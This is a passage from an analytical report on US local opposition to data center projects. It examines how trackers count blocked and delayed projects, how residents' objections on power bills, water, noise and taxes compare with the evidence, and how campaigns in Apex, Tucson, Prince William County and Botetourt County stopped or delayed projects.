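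Data Center Watch's first report says that a blocked project becomes a delayed one if the developer revives it, but the report does not apply this rule consistently. It kept DC Blox's original plan in Henrico County, Virginia, on the blocked list, even though the company's smaller building is on the same property. In Burns Harbor, Indiana, another developer withdrew its petition but planned to revise it, and the report listed that project as delayed. Moving DC Blox's plan to the delayed list would shift $500 million from blocked to delayed and leave the combined total of $64 billion unchanged.

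Counting a project in two periods would cause a larger error. The first report listed the PW Digital Gateway as delayed, but its two developers have since given up on it, according to the University of Florida. If Data Center Watch later recorded it as blocked, the same $24.7 billion would appear in the totals for two periods. Each entry would be accurate for its period, but anyone who added the totals together would count the money twice.

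It can be hard to choose a date for a blocked or delayed project. The San Marcos project, for example, could reasonably be counted in any of three quarters. The planning commission rejected it in March 2025, and in August a council vote fell short of the required supermajority. The developer then revived the plan with stricter promises on water, and the council turned it down in February 2026.

### Are the counts independent?

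Several organizations have published the rise from 6 cancellations to 25, which makes it look better confirmed than it is. Uptime Intelligence credits the numbers to Heatmap and adds a few cases of its own from 2026. Gutierrez presents the same numbers among Carbon Direct's findings, but cites Heatmap's article in a footnote. The numbers cannot be counts from Carbon Direct's own dataset, which has only 46 projects, including the stalled ones. The 6 and 25 cancellations, plus the "more than 20" that the white paper adds for early 2026, total more than 51.

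Carbon Direct also used Data Center Watch as a source for finding projects, so the two lists overlap. Its later work under the name Relae seems more independent. Johnson gives Relae's count for the third quarter of 2025 as seven, while Heatmap's figures imply about ten. Industrial Info Resources keeps its own database of industrial projects. The database includes failures from every cause, so it can confirm that many data centers were failing, but not why.

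The publications also contain errors. Data Center Watch's two values for 2025 differ by less than 3%. Carbon Direct's five outcome categories add up to 47 projects instead of 46. Egan's July article gives 353 projects and $205 billion in the text but 351 and $250 billion in a list of key numbers. The dollar amounts probably differ because someone transposed two digits. The largest error is in Johnson's report, which gives a total of $271 million for projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024. Relae must mean billions, since McLaren reports $64 billion for the third quarter alone. Adding that to Carbon Direct's $170 billion up to May gives $234 billion.

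### What the trackers sell

All of these organizations sell information or advice about the projects they count. In January 2026, Data Center Watch described itself as a consulting firm that helps clients "identify and evaluate political risks to large data center projects." Exponent notes that Data Center Watch's parent, 10a Labs, does research for AI companies and American technology firms. Carbon Direct (2026) names Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the companies it works with and offers developers and investors advice on community opposition before they choose a site. Industrial Info Resources sells project data and sales leads. Heatmap sells reader memberships, and it sells data through Heatmap Pro.

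Developers' worries about opposition are good for firms that sell advice on it, which probably affects how those firms present their numbers. Carbon Direct's headline figure comes from the top of its range. Data Center Watch called the first quarter of 2026 "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike," which three months of data could not establish. Its count fell by 40% in the next quarter, though one lower quarter does not prove the description wrong.

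None of this suggests that the firms invent cases. Their customers are mostly on the industry's side of these disputes, and a developer would quickly notice a false entry about its own project. The paywalls limit confidence in the totals more than the firms' motives do. Anyone can compare the Tract or Santa Clara entries in the first report with local records for free, but checking the 20 projects behind the $98 billion first requires a $2,500 purchase.

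## What do residents object to, and does the evidence support them?

Opponents most often talk about electricity, water and land, and many are also angry about how officials handled the deal. Data centers have raised electricity costs in the PJM grid region, but the national evidence is mixed. Whether a project strains the local water supply depends mostly on how it cools its computers. The noise residents hear depends largely on how close they live to the project. A data center can bring a local government a lot of tax revenue, unless the government waives most of it.

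### What opponents say

For *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) collected 798 Reddit posts about data centers and their 102,328 comments, spanning more than a decade up to January 2026. Two human reviewers labeled a sample of 300 posts as for, against or neither. A language model, DeepSeek v3.1, then labeled the full set by the same rules. The model agreed with the reviewers 83% as much as they agreed with each other.

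The model classed 31% of the posts as against data centers, 12% as in favor and 57% as taking no position. The opposing posts drew about 8.5 times as many comments as the favorable ones. Software sorted 243 opposing posts into four themes, with five posts left over:

| Theme | Posts | Share of opposing posts |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use of scarce water and power | 104 | 42.8% |
| Disputed approvals and secrecy | 83 | 34.2% |
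| Political opposition, including calls for a pause | 31 | 12.8% |
| Who benefits and who pays | 20 | 8.2% |

These shares are rough because Reddit users are not a cross-section of the people who live near data centers, and some posts concerned projects in Canada. Under the labeling rules, any post that expressed concern about water or electricity also counted as opposition, which probably makes resource worries look more dominant than they are.

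In *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026) searched nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings in 48 states and found 1,707 meetings that discussed data centers. The share of meetings that discussed them rose from less than 1% in early 2023 to nearly 10% from March 2026 onward. Land use, infrastructure, electricity, water and other utilities each came up in roughly 25% to 40% of the data center meetings. Noise and traffic came up in only 10% to 15%, but speakers were especially negative about noise, and even more negative about air quality. They were most positive about economic development.

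Officials spoke more favorably about data centers than the public did. When only officials spoke, positive remarks led negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points. When members of the public did more than three-quarters of the talking, negative remarks led by about 60 points. Adhikari (2026), in *Real Fears, Travelling Facts*, found a similar gap in 3,332 mentions of Google, Amazon and Meta data centers at meetings in 46 states. The public's mentions were 77% negative, compared with 24% for officials. People with a complaint are more likely to attend a hearing, so neither study shows what most residents think.

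### Secrecy

In Hermantown, Minnesota, residents say the city quietly amended its zoning so that a data center could qualify as "light industrial," and did not disclose that the project was Google's. According to Adhikari, the public learned of nondisclosure agreements only through public records requests. A local group, Stop The Hermantown Data Center, appeared at meetings at least seven times in three months.

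The industry has no common rule on what to tell residents, or when. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Heatmap that there was no standard set of best practices for transparency because developers differ in size and structure. He said many do hold public meetings and share information about water use.

The objection to secrecy is the best supported, because it concerns what officials have already done, and the Virginia count in the first section shows how common nondisclosure agreements are. Secrecy does not show that a project is harmful, but it keeps residents from finding out in time whether it is. The objection is strongest where officials promise silence and negotiate the main terms before residents know a project exists, and much weaker where the council publishes those terms well before it votes.

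### Opposition to AI itself

Some people object to what data centers are used for. In the opposing posts that Koyama and colleagues studied, the phrases that drew the most engagement came from news of Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause on new AI data centers. One commenter complained that people can no longer opt out of AI when they search, shop or work. A Caltech policy center notes that Sanders and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, have both criticized data centers' effect on jobs. Tech Policy Press also describes resentment of the way very large companies use their power.

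It is hard to tell how common these views are, because Rauh and colleagues had their software look for a fixed list of topics that included neither AI nor secrecy. The Reddit analysis also produced no separate theme for AI.

Some residents oppose data centers because of AI's effects on employment. Refusing a data center doesn't protect a town from those effects, since its employers can use models that run elsewhere. The objection is therefore a practical reason to reject a particular site only if enough places refuse data centers that the whole industry slows. It can still be a sincere moral reason not to host one.

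### Electricity bills

An electricity bill covers the electricity and the wires that deliver it. A large new customer can raise or lower the cost of both.

In PJM's service area, part of the supply cost is a payment for capacity, meaning power plants' promise to be available when demand is highest. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year and holds an auction. It accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity, then pays every accepted plant the price of the most expensive accepted offer. If new data centers push up the forecast faster than companies can build power plants, the price rises for all capacity, including what existing households need.

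PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27, according to *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), an article for an Illinois consumer group. Assuming a household accounts for 3 kilowatts of peak demand, its annual cost would rise from about $32 to $360. Data centers caused only part of this increase. The *Market Monitor Report* (Monitoring Analytics, 2026), by PJM's independent market monitor, attributes 46% of capacity charges over four auctions, or $29.4 billion, to data centers.

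Customers also pay for data centers that developers have not yet built. Utility Dive reported that these facilities accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in costs attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction.

Monitoring Analytics estimates that wholesale power cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026 and would have cost $103.40 without data centers' effect on capacity prices. That is an increase of 10.7%. (Monitoring Analytics gives 9.7% because it divides the difference by the higher price.) The difference is about 1.1 cents per kWh, or around $10 a month for the average American household if suppliers pass it on in full.

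The estimate leaves out any effect on transmission costs or the price of the electricity itself (Utility Dive, 2026), so the full effect could be larger. Yet data centers do not explain most of the recent increase. Wholesale costs were $38.34 per megawatt-hour higher than a year earlier, and about 61% of the rise came from electricity prices, which were exceptionally high in January.

A data center can also raise bills through new wires and substations. A utility may build these for one campus and divide the cost among all its customers. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident near the canceled project in Wake County, North Carolina, told local media that the cost of such improvements "doesn't go to the developer," Fortune reported. Evidence from PJM supports her concern. *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025), from the advocacy group Union of Concerned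 Scientists, counted $4.3 billion in projects approved in 2024 solely to connect data centers, with customers in seven states paying. Jacobs (2025), who did the analysis, found another $3 billion in 2025. The group says the rules for sharing transmission costs did not anticipate single customers this large.

Data centers can also raise electricity bills in other states. Maryland's consumer advocate says homeowners there will pay an extra $1.6 billion over ten years for transmission projects driven mainly by data centers elsewhere, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Push to Add $1.6 Billion to Maryland Power Bills, State Says* (2026). That figure comes from a complaint to federal regulators, so PJM, the regional grid operator, may dispute it.

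A data center can also lower bills, because much of the cost of a power system is fixed. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 10 billion kWh, so that each kWh carries 10 cents of those costs. A 300 MW campus running at full power would buy another 2.6 billion kWh a year. If every customer pays the same rate, there are three possible outcomes:

- If the existing system can serve the campus, the fixed cost falls to 7.9 cents per kWh.
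- If the utility must spend another $400 million a year, it rises to 11.1 cents.
- If the utility commits to that spending and the campus never opens, it rises to 14 cents.

In this example, other customers benefit as long as the campus adds less than about $263 million a year in fixed costs.

In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered average residential electricity rates by about 6%, with each 10% increase in capacity lowering them by about 0.4%. The study comes from the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund. Comparing states' electricity prices directly could mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. The researchers instead used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 plan gave each state. Data centers need fiber-optic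 cables, which tend to follow highways, so the plan influenced where developers built but had little to do with modern electricity prices.

This is good evidence that data centers need not raise bills, but it has limits. The highway plan predicts data center growth only weakly, although the researchers used a statistical test suited to that problem. A comparison between states can also miss costs that all the states in a grid region share. The data end in 2024, before the first of the four PJM auctions took effect in June 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that the effect could reverse if equipment shortages or slow permits make new supply expensive.

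Other national estimates are also small, but in the opposite direction. A working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that data centers had raised residential rates by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania found the effect was probably small. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that rates tended to rise less in states where demand grew, but the PJM region was an exception, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) by the energy consultancy E3.

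PJM probably differs because demand there is growing faster than supply. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, states that PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW by 2030, while obstacles outside the market slow power plant construction. Delays also occur outside PJM. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), a county-level study covering 2010 to 2024, finds a lag in grid construction three years after a county's first data center arrives.

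Data centers may also raise household electricity costs in Texas. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled the effect of opening all 371 projects announced there, totaling 38.9 GW, by 2030. In their main case, residential costs in summer rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or $16.40 a month for a household using 1,000 kWh. Wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase, and transmission charges caused the rest. If data centers paid no share of the transmission costs, the increase was 1.87 cents per kWh.

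Developers are unlikely to build everything they have announced, but building less would not reduce the increase in electricity prices proportionally. With only a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase was 0.67 cents per kWh, compared with 1.12 cents for all of it. Any increase may also affect some households more than others. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) describes a study that found a disproportionate burden on lower-income rural households.

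Residents are right to worry about electricity bills where supply is tight and the rules spread a data center's costs over all customers. They have less reason to worry where the grid has spare capacity and the developer pays for its own connection. Regulators also have to make sure customers receive any savings. *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* (Burgess 2026) argues that some utilities set rates by combining updated costs with older, lower sales figures, which keeps rates higher than they should be.

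Even where residents are right that data centers raise electricity bills, blocking a nearby project does little to lower theirs. Sherman notes that capacity auctions cover several states and that a utility spreads its delivery costs across its whole territory. If the developer builds elsewhere in the same grid region, the town's residents could face much the same increase without the project's tax revenue.

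### Water

The main ways of cooling a data center use very different amounts of water. An evaporative system removes heat by turning some of its water to vapor, and that water is lost to the local supply. A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid and usually releases the heat through fans or chillers. It uses far less water but may need more electricity, as Koyama and colleagues point out.

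Evaporating about 1.5 liters of water removes one kWh of heat. A 300 MW campus running at full power produces 7.2 million kWh of heat a day. If it removed all that heat by evaporation, it would lose about 10.8 million liters, or 2.9 million gallons, every day. That would be 24% of the supply in a city whose water system delivers 12 million gallons a day.

Actual use can be far lower. Koyama and colleagues cite Amazon's reported global average of 0.12 liters for each kWh its computing equipment uses. At that rate, the same campus would need at most 230,000 gallons a day, about 2% of the city's supply. But that average covers many climates and cooling systems, so it does not show what a particular building will use on a hot afternoon. Evaporative systems need the most water in hot weather, when lawns and farms also need more.

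The high estimate is plausible for a small town. Data centers in Georgia may need as much as 25% of a community's water supply, according to *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026), a report on a meeting of local experts. Data centers usually strain the municipal water system first, because most buy treated water from the city instead of drawing it from a river. A single large customer can force the city to expand its pipes and treatment plants years early, and households may then pay higher water rates. Developers often choose sites south of metropolitan Atlanta, where state officials consider water sources too small to provide much for cities and industry. El Paso's water utility has also warned that large industrial users could strain its supply, Adhikari reports.

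A data center also uses water indirectly, because many power plants evaporate water to cool their steam. If closed-loop cooling uses more electricity, this offsets some of the water it saves on site, but usually not much. For example, if it raises a campus's electricity use by 10% and the power plant evaporates one liter per kWh, the plant evaporates an extra 0.1 liters for every kWh the campus originally used, while the campus saves up to 1.5 liters on site. The power plant may also be in another river basin, or the extra electricity may come from wind or solar, which use very little water.

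Residents often cite a pollution case in Morrow County, Oregon, where Amazon opened a data center in 2011. Amazon agreed in March 2026 to pay $20.5 million to settle a lawsuit over nitrate in the groundwater, without admitting guilt. The contamination is serious, and one speaker elsewhere correctly said that 68 of 70 wells tested exceeded the federal limit. But Amazon was one of 17 defendants, and Oregon had flagged the problem by 1990. Farms, food processors and wastewater from the local port all contributed, and the data centers' cooling concentrates nitrate already in the water.

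Adhikari found that the story grew as people repeated it around the country. A speaker in Kansas said the nitrates had caused rare cancers and miscarriages, a link that no official public health study has established. One speaker told a Michigan legislative committee that Amazon's data center had caused a 46% increase in rare cancers, a number that does not appear in the reporting.

Residents have good reason to fear a water shortage when a data center with a large evaporative cooling system would rely on a small or drought-prone supply. They have little reason to fear one when the project uses closed-loop cooling or recycled wastewater that the city does not need. A council can settle much of the dispute before it votes by asking for the cooling design, the project's maximum water use on the hottest day and the water system's spare capacity, none of which can be learned from a company-wide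 annual average.

### Noise and air pollution

Larry Shank asked officials in East Vincent Township, Pennsylvania, "Would you want this built in your backyard?", according to Fortune (2026). Noise and exhaust affect nearby residents much more than other people in the county, which helps explain why fewer speakers raise them but those who do are so negative.

Most of the constant noise comes from the fans and chillers that remove heat. If one cooling unit produces 65 decibels at 50 feet, a hundred identical units together would produce about 85 decibels at that distance. Sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so at 400 feet the level would be about 67 decibels, which is louder than normal conversation. At 1,600 feet it would be about 55 decibels, which is somewhat quieter than conversation but could still disturb people trying to sleep with the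 windows open.

This calculation leaves out walls, hills and weather, and a large campus spreads its equipment over a wide area, so a real project needs its own sound study. Noise rules usually use a decibel scale that gives little weight to low frequencies, so a data center can comply with a local limit while its neighbors still hear a hum. The closed-loop cooling that residents may seek in order to save water can make the noise worse, because a system that releases heat into dry air may need more fans.

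Air pollution depends mainly on whether the site generates its own power. Backup diesel generators normally run only for tests and power failures. A gas plant that powers the campus around the clock runs 175 times as long as a backup generator that runs 50 hours a year. Diesel engines may pollute more per hour, and many running at once during a blackout could briefly pollute the air nearby, but on-site gas turbines can pollute it continuously. Rogers and colleagues report that developers are building gas plants on their sites while they wait for grid connections. A Reddit post in Koyama and colleagues' sample described plans for 15 gas turbines, totaling 225 MW, for the first phase of a project in Independence, Missouri.

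Local gas plants can also limit cost increases for other electricity customers. In Zhou and colleagues' Texas model, residential costs across the state rose by 0.92 cents per kWh when new gas plants were allowed next to data centers, compared with 1.64 cents when they were not. The model put 26.9 GW of gas plants at 44 of the 51 data center locations, where people living nearby would be exposed to the exhaust.

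Noise is a reasonable objection when large cooling equipment would stand within a few hundred feet of homes, especially if the developer has no binding limit on nighttime and low-frequency sound. Distance, barriers and quieter equipment can solve much of the problem. The air quality objection is strong for a site that runs gas turbines continuously near homes, and weaker for one that takes its power from the grid and seldom uses its generators. In both cases, the permit can limit hours of operation and require pollution controls.

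### Jobs, taxes and subsidies

Data centers need many workers during construction but few afterward. Adhikari found that council members in Bossier Parish, Louisiana, praised an Amazon facility across the river for bringing 500 construction jobs and 270 permanent ones. The Virginia figures given earlier show a much steeper drop after construction. Construction can last for years on a campus built in phases, but many workers may come from outside the county.

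Tax revenue is usually the better argument for a project, because the buildings and computers are worth so much. Council members in Seguin, Texas, mentioned Meta's data center 53 times at meetings and never negatively, mostly because of the taxes it would bring. In Virginia, the industry can supply almost a third of a locality's revenue.

A county can give much of this money away in advance. Suppose the 300 MW campus would owe $20 million a year in property tax and cost the county $2 million a year in services, as in the first section's example. It has five buildings with 50 permanent workers each, for a total of 250. Over the first ten years, the county's results depend on the tax abatement:

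| | No abatement | Half of the tax waived | All of the tax waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property tax received | $200 million | $100 million | $0 |
| Cost of services | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Net gain or loss | $180 million gain | $80 million gain | $20 million loss |
| Tax waived per permanent job | $0 | $400,000 | $800,000 |

The county gains $80 million from the middle deal if the developer would otherwise have built elsewhere, but if the developer would have come anyway, the county has given up $100 million unnecessarily.

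Once the full waiver ends, the county may collect less than the expected $20 million a year, because computers lose value quickly. If the owner does not replace them, the property could be worth much less by the eleventh year, and the county would have waived the tax when the property was worth most. New equipment could bring the tax back up. The county can protect itself by shortening the abatement, excluding computers from it, or requiring a minimum annual payment.

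A state may lose money on a data center even when the county gains. Rogers and colleagues cite an analysis of 36 states that have authorized tax incentives for new data centers. If a state waives sales tax on the computers while the county collects property tax on them, the county could support a project that costs taxpayers elsewhere in the state more than they receive.

Generous deals for developers can create opposition. Miklian found that residents of Waterloo, Iowa, pressed for a pause on data centers after learning that the city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar.

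As opponents say, a data center creates few permanent jobs for the size of the investment. But the claim that it brings no local benefit is often wrong, because a lightly subsidized campus can pay for far more public services than it uses. The financial objection is strongest when the county waives most of the tax for many years, or when the developer would probably have built there without the subsidy.

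## How does a local campaign stop or delay a project?

Residents have the most influence while a project still needs a vote, so most campaigns try to persuade elected officials to reject or delay it. After an approval, opponents usually have to show that the officials made a legal mistake, or replace those officials. Even a unanimous refusal may not stop a project if the developer can build without that approval or sue to get it.

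### Hearings and petitions

Residents often begin by turning out in large numbers before a rezoning vote. Their comments have no legal force, but officials are free to refuse a rezoning, and most will want those residents' votes at the next election. In Boulder City, Nevada, officials postponed a hearing on an 88.5-acre data center after residents protested and spoke against it at a public input session, according to *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction*. Officials in a township south of Lansing, Michigan, acted even sooner, telling developers to "cease all efforts" days after the developers announced that they were exploring a site, House (2026) reports in *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin*.

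A large turnout at a hearing does not guarantee that officials will reject a project. In December 2023, supervisors in Prince William County, Virginia, heard more than 17 hours of public comment on the PW Digital Gateway and then approved it by one vote. Opponents had argued in an earlier lawsuit that supervisors had a legal duty to "listen to and consider" what speakers told them. Virginia's Court of Appeals rejected that argument, as Judge Raphael recounts in *Board of County Supervisors v. Oak Valley Homeowners Association* (2026).

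An ordinary petition also has no legal force, though it shows officials how many people object and gives organizers a list of supporters to contact. Some states, however, let landowners near a proposed rezoning file a protest petition, and if enough of them sign, the governing body needs a supermajority to approve the change. If a ten-member board normally needs six votes but needs eight after a valid protest petition, opponents can block the rezoning by winning over three members instead of five.

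Landowners used this method against a $12 billion campus that the developer Red Wolf proposed in Kansas City, Kansas. The rezoning of the northern tract fell short of the required supermajority, Data Center Watch reported in November 2025, and the southern tract went forward only after eight people withdrew their signatures. Two plaintiffs then sued, alleging that Red Wolf and a law firm had helped arrange the withdrawals. A judge let the case over the southern tract proceed, which left the future of the whole campus uncertain.

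### Moratoriums and zoning changes

Residents usually have to win a moratorium before the developer files an application. Lyon Township, Michigan, adopted a 180-day moratorium in May 2026, too late to affect at least one project, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers* (2026). Judges consider whether a moratorium's length is reasonable given the time a community needs to study the subject and rewrite its zoning, and they have generally accepted six months to a year.

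A developer may sue a city over a moratorium. The developers of a proposed 100 MW data center on a former steel site in Gibraltar, Michigan, sued the city over the one it passed (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*).

By-right projects are harder to fight because they need no vote. Opponents can appeal the staff's decision that a data center fits an existing zoning category, usually to a zoning appeals board and then in court. They can also press the council to require a special permit, which brings back the public hearing. In September 2026, Prince William County's supervisors voted unanimously to end automatic approvals (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). Such a change helps opponents most against projects that do not yet have vested rights to build under the old rules.

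### Records requests and tax breaks

A public records request can reveal a project while residents still have time to act, though it cannot stop the project by itself. In Pima County, Arizona, county staff spent months quietly evaluating a data center on 160 acres near Sahuarita. The public learned of it in September 2026 because a local newsletter had requested the county's internal records (Ferguson, 2026, *What is Project Gravel?*).

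The county had already tried to limit this kind of secrecy. In September 2025, after a bitter dispute over another data center, Project Blue, supervisors required new nondisclosure agreements to have an expiration date. Older agreements stayed secret because a legal analysis reportedly concluded that the county could not amend existing contracts. *Another secret data center* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that a year later the supervisors were considering a change that could close this gap.

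Opponents can also contest tax abatements, which often have their own hearings and deadlines. A developer denied an abatement can still build, but the project will be less profitable, which matters most if the developer has not yet committed to the site. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a measure requiring their approval before the city grants tax incentives to large projects, though business groups have challenged it in court.

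### Lawsuits, elections and suppliers

Judges in these cases usually decide whether officials followed the required steps, such as publishing a notice or discussing a contract in public, rather than whether a data center is a good idea. The plaintiff must have standing, which normally means showing a specific harm. In the earlier Prince William case, the Court of Appeals accepted plaintiffs who lived within 2,000 feet of the affected area and described such harms. Deadlines are short, and Virginia allows only 30 days to challenge a local decision over defective notice, so a group that starts looking for a lawyer after the vote may miss the deadline.

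Voters can also remove the officials who approved a project. In Festus, Missouri, they ousted every council member who had voted for a $6 billion data center. New officials usually cannot cancel a valid permit once the developer has a vested right, but they can refuse approvals the project still needs, renegotiate, or stop defending the earlier decision in court.

Some campaigns target the power or water a project needs from outside. Residents of Fredonia and Saukville, Wisconsin, have opposed the routes of power lines that would serve a Vantage data center in Port Washington. Their towns have no vote on the data center, so they took their case to the state utility regulator, which chooses the route. In Tucson, a recycling company stopped selling water to Project Blue's construction crews after a public backlash (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*).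 A builder can often find another supplier, so pressure on suppliers is more likely to cause inconvenience than a long delay.

### Five disputes and where they stand

The table applies Data Center Watch's published definitions to five disputes. The classifications are estimates, because the tracker's recent project lists are not free to read.

| Project | Opponents' main success | Latest status | Likely classification now |
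|---|---|---|---|
| New Hill Digital Campus, Apex, North Carolina | Withdrawal before a vote | Withdrawn, but the developer may return | Blocked |
| Project Blue, near Tucson, Arizona | Unanimous refusal by the city council | Under construction | Neither |
| PW Digital Gateway, Virginia | Court ruling that voided the rezonings | Abandoned | Blocked |
| Google campus, Botetourt County, Virginia | Court order halting construction | Halted until the county holds a new hearing | Delayed |
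| Saline Township, Michigan | Refusal by the township board, 4 to 1 | Under construction | Neither |

Heatmap Pro's count of cancellations would probably include just the Apex and Prince William projects.

### Apex: the developer leaves before a vote

Residents of Wake County, North Carolina, learned in August 2025 that Natelli Investments wanted to build a data center near the town of Apex. Bisnow's *Apex Data Center Scrapped* reports that the site was 189 acres of former farmland near a nuclear plant and that the plan included about 80 backup generators. Bisnow lists the campus at 250 MW, but WUNC's *Proposed data center in Wake County is withdrawing its application* (2026) lists it at 300 MW.

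Natelli needed the town to annex the land, rezone it and change its zoning ordinance, which did not permit data centers. Opponents used the time this took to organize, and by January 2026 they had a petition and a new group, the Protect Wake County Coalition. The campaign told people who had signed the petition that residents would end up paying for the project through higher utility bills (Cash, 2026, *Wake County Data Center Proposal Update*).

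Natelli withdrew both applications on March 5, 2026. In a statement quoted in INDY Week's *Apex data center application withdrawn by developer*, it pointed out that the town was still deliberating over the zoning changes. Apex's mayor pro tem, Terry Mahaffey, told Bae (2026), in *Data center developer pulls back from Apex for now*, that the developer had "an aggressive timetable" that may not have fit the town's process. Natelli said it might revisit the project if the town allows data centers. Apex later approved a 12-month moratorium, according to *Southeast Raleigh Data Center Proposal Withdrawn After Community Pushback*, an article by the local real estate agency EV Real Estate.

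Opposition probably contributed a good deal to this outcome, but it was not the only cause. Officials had some reason to approve the project because the town's growth plan already designated the land for industry, but months of protest gave them cause to go slowly. Writing rules for an unfamiliar kind of building would have taken time even without the protests. Neither Natelli's statement nor Mahaffey's explanation mentions a shortage of power or money.

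A smaller proposal in the same county ended similarly. In August 2026, a company withdrew its request for Raleigh to annex a site for a data center of about 100,000 square feet, after residents objected and council members expressed doubts. The company's identity was still unclear when it withdrew, according to ABC11's *Raleigh data center proposal withdrawn after community opposition* (2026).

### Tucson: a unanimous refusal that did not stop construction

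Project Blue is a 290-acre campus that Beale Infrastructure is building southeast of Tucson. In June 2025, Pima County's supervisors approved the sale and rezoning of the land, which lay outside the city. Beale also wanted Tucson to annex the land, which would have given the campus access to city water. Residents crowded public meetings that summer, largely because of the water the campus would use in a desert. In August, the city council voted unanimously against the project.

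The vote ruled out annexation, but the county's approvals remained. Beale switched to a cooling design that needed much less water and went ahead outside the city. By December 2026, crews had cleared the site and drilled wells, and Beale said it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). The company that owns the wells has state permits to pump about 31 million gallons a year, or about 85,000 gallons a day. That is about 3% of what the 300 MW campus in the previous section would lose with fully evaporative cooling.

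In the summer of 2025, a tracker could reasonably have listed Project Blue as blocked or delayed, but it is neither now. The opposition affected the water supply and probably the cooling design, which were among residents' main concerns, but it did not keep the data center out. The city's refusal would have stopped the project only if Beale had needed something that only the city could provide.

### Prince William County: a missed newspaper notice

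The PW Digital Gateway began in late 2020, when landowners approached county supervisors about selling their property to data center developers. The plan grew to as many as 37 buildings beside Manassas National Battlefield Park. Supervisors amended the county's long-term plan in November 2022 to allow a data center corridor, and the developers then applied for three rezonings. In November 2023, the planning commission recommended denying all three.

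The county scheduled the supervisors' hearing for December 12, 2023. State law required two newspaper notices at least six days apart, and the county's ordinance required at least five days between the second notice and the hearing. Notices on November 28 and December 5 would have met both rules. But the county clerk did not confirm the order with The Washington Post, so the November 28 notice never ran.

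The county instead published notices on December 2, 5 and 9. No two satisfied both rules. The December 5 notice came too soon after the one on December 2, and the December 9 notice came only three days before the hearing. The county also failed to make the proposed ordinances available for inspection until December 7. One supervisor moved to postpone the hearing until the county had given proper notice, but the motion failed 5 to 3. The supervisors approved the rezonings 4 to 3, with one abstention, at the end of a 27-hour meeting.

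A homeowners' association and other landowners challenged the Digital Gateway rezonings in court within the 30-day limit. A circuit judge voided the rezonings in August 2025, and the Court of Appeals upheld the ruling on March 31, 2026. The appeals court held that residents could enforce the notice rules even if they had known about the hearing and spoken at it. American Battlefield Trust's *A Win for Historic Manassas Battlefield and Nearby Residents* reports that the supervisors then voted unanimously not to appeal. Compass Datacenters, one of the two developers, also dropped out. Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026) reports that the other developer, QTS, withdrew its appeal on July 2 and ended the project.

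The notice error alone would not have stopped the project, because the county could have advertised properly and voted again. But by then voters had removed supporters of the project from the board, and the new board would not have approved it, according to Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation. In All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026), she credits public opposition with ending the project. Merritt is not neutral, since the National Trust filed a brief on the residents' side, but the board's later votes support her account. In July 2026 it unanimously refused a plan change for another data center development, of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026).

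Power supply could have become a problem for the Digital Gateway later. An opponent estimated that the project would have needed 3 to 6 GW, and the plans showed 14 substations. But the project ended before power became a problem, so it ended mostly because of opposition.

### Botetourt County: a ruling that may only cause a delay

Another Virginia court ruling leaves more room for a second attempt. On June 24, 2025, Botetourt County's supervisors voted 5 to 0 to approve an agreement for a Google campus. Robert Dallas, who lives less than half a mile from the site, sued on November 2, 2026. He alleged that the agreement was not on the published agenda, and that the board added it during the meeting and approved it without discussion after a closed session.

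A judge ruled on November 23 that Botetourt County's board had violated Virginia's open-government law. He rescinded the county's actions since the June 2025 meeting, stopped construction of the Google data center and required the board to hold a proper public hearing before it acts again, according to All Virginia News' *Judge halts Google data center construction in Botetourt County* (2026).

Opposition caused this delay, since construction was going ahead until a neighbor sued. Whether it becomes a cancellation depends on the supervisors and Google. If the supervisors still want the campus, they can hold the hearing and approve the agreement again. Residents therefore have to follow their court victory with a political campaign. Opponents in Prince William County had already largely won theirs by the time of the appeal ruling.

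### Saline Township: a refusal the township could not afford to defend

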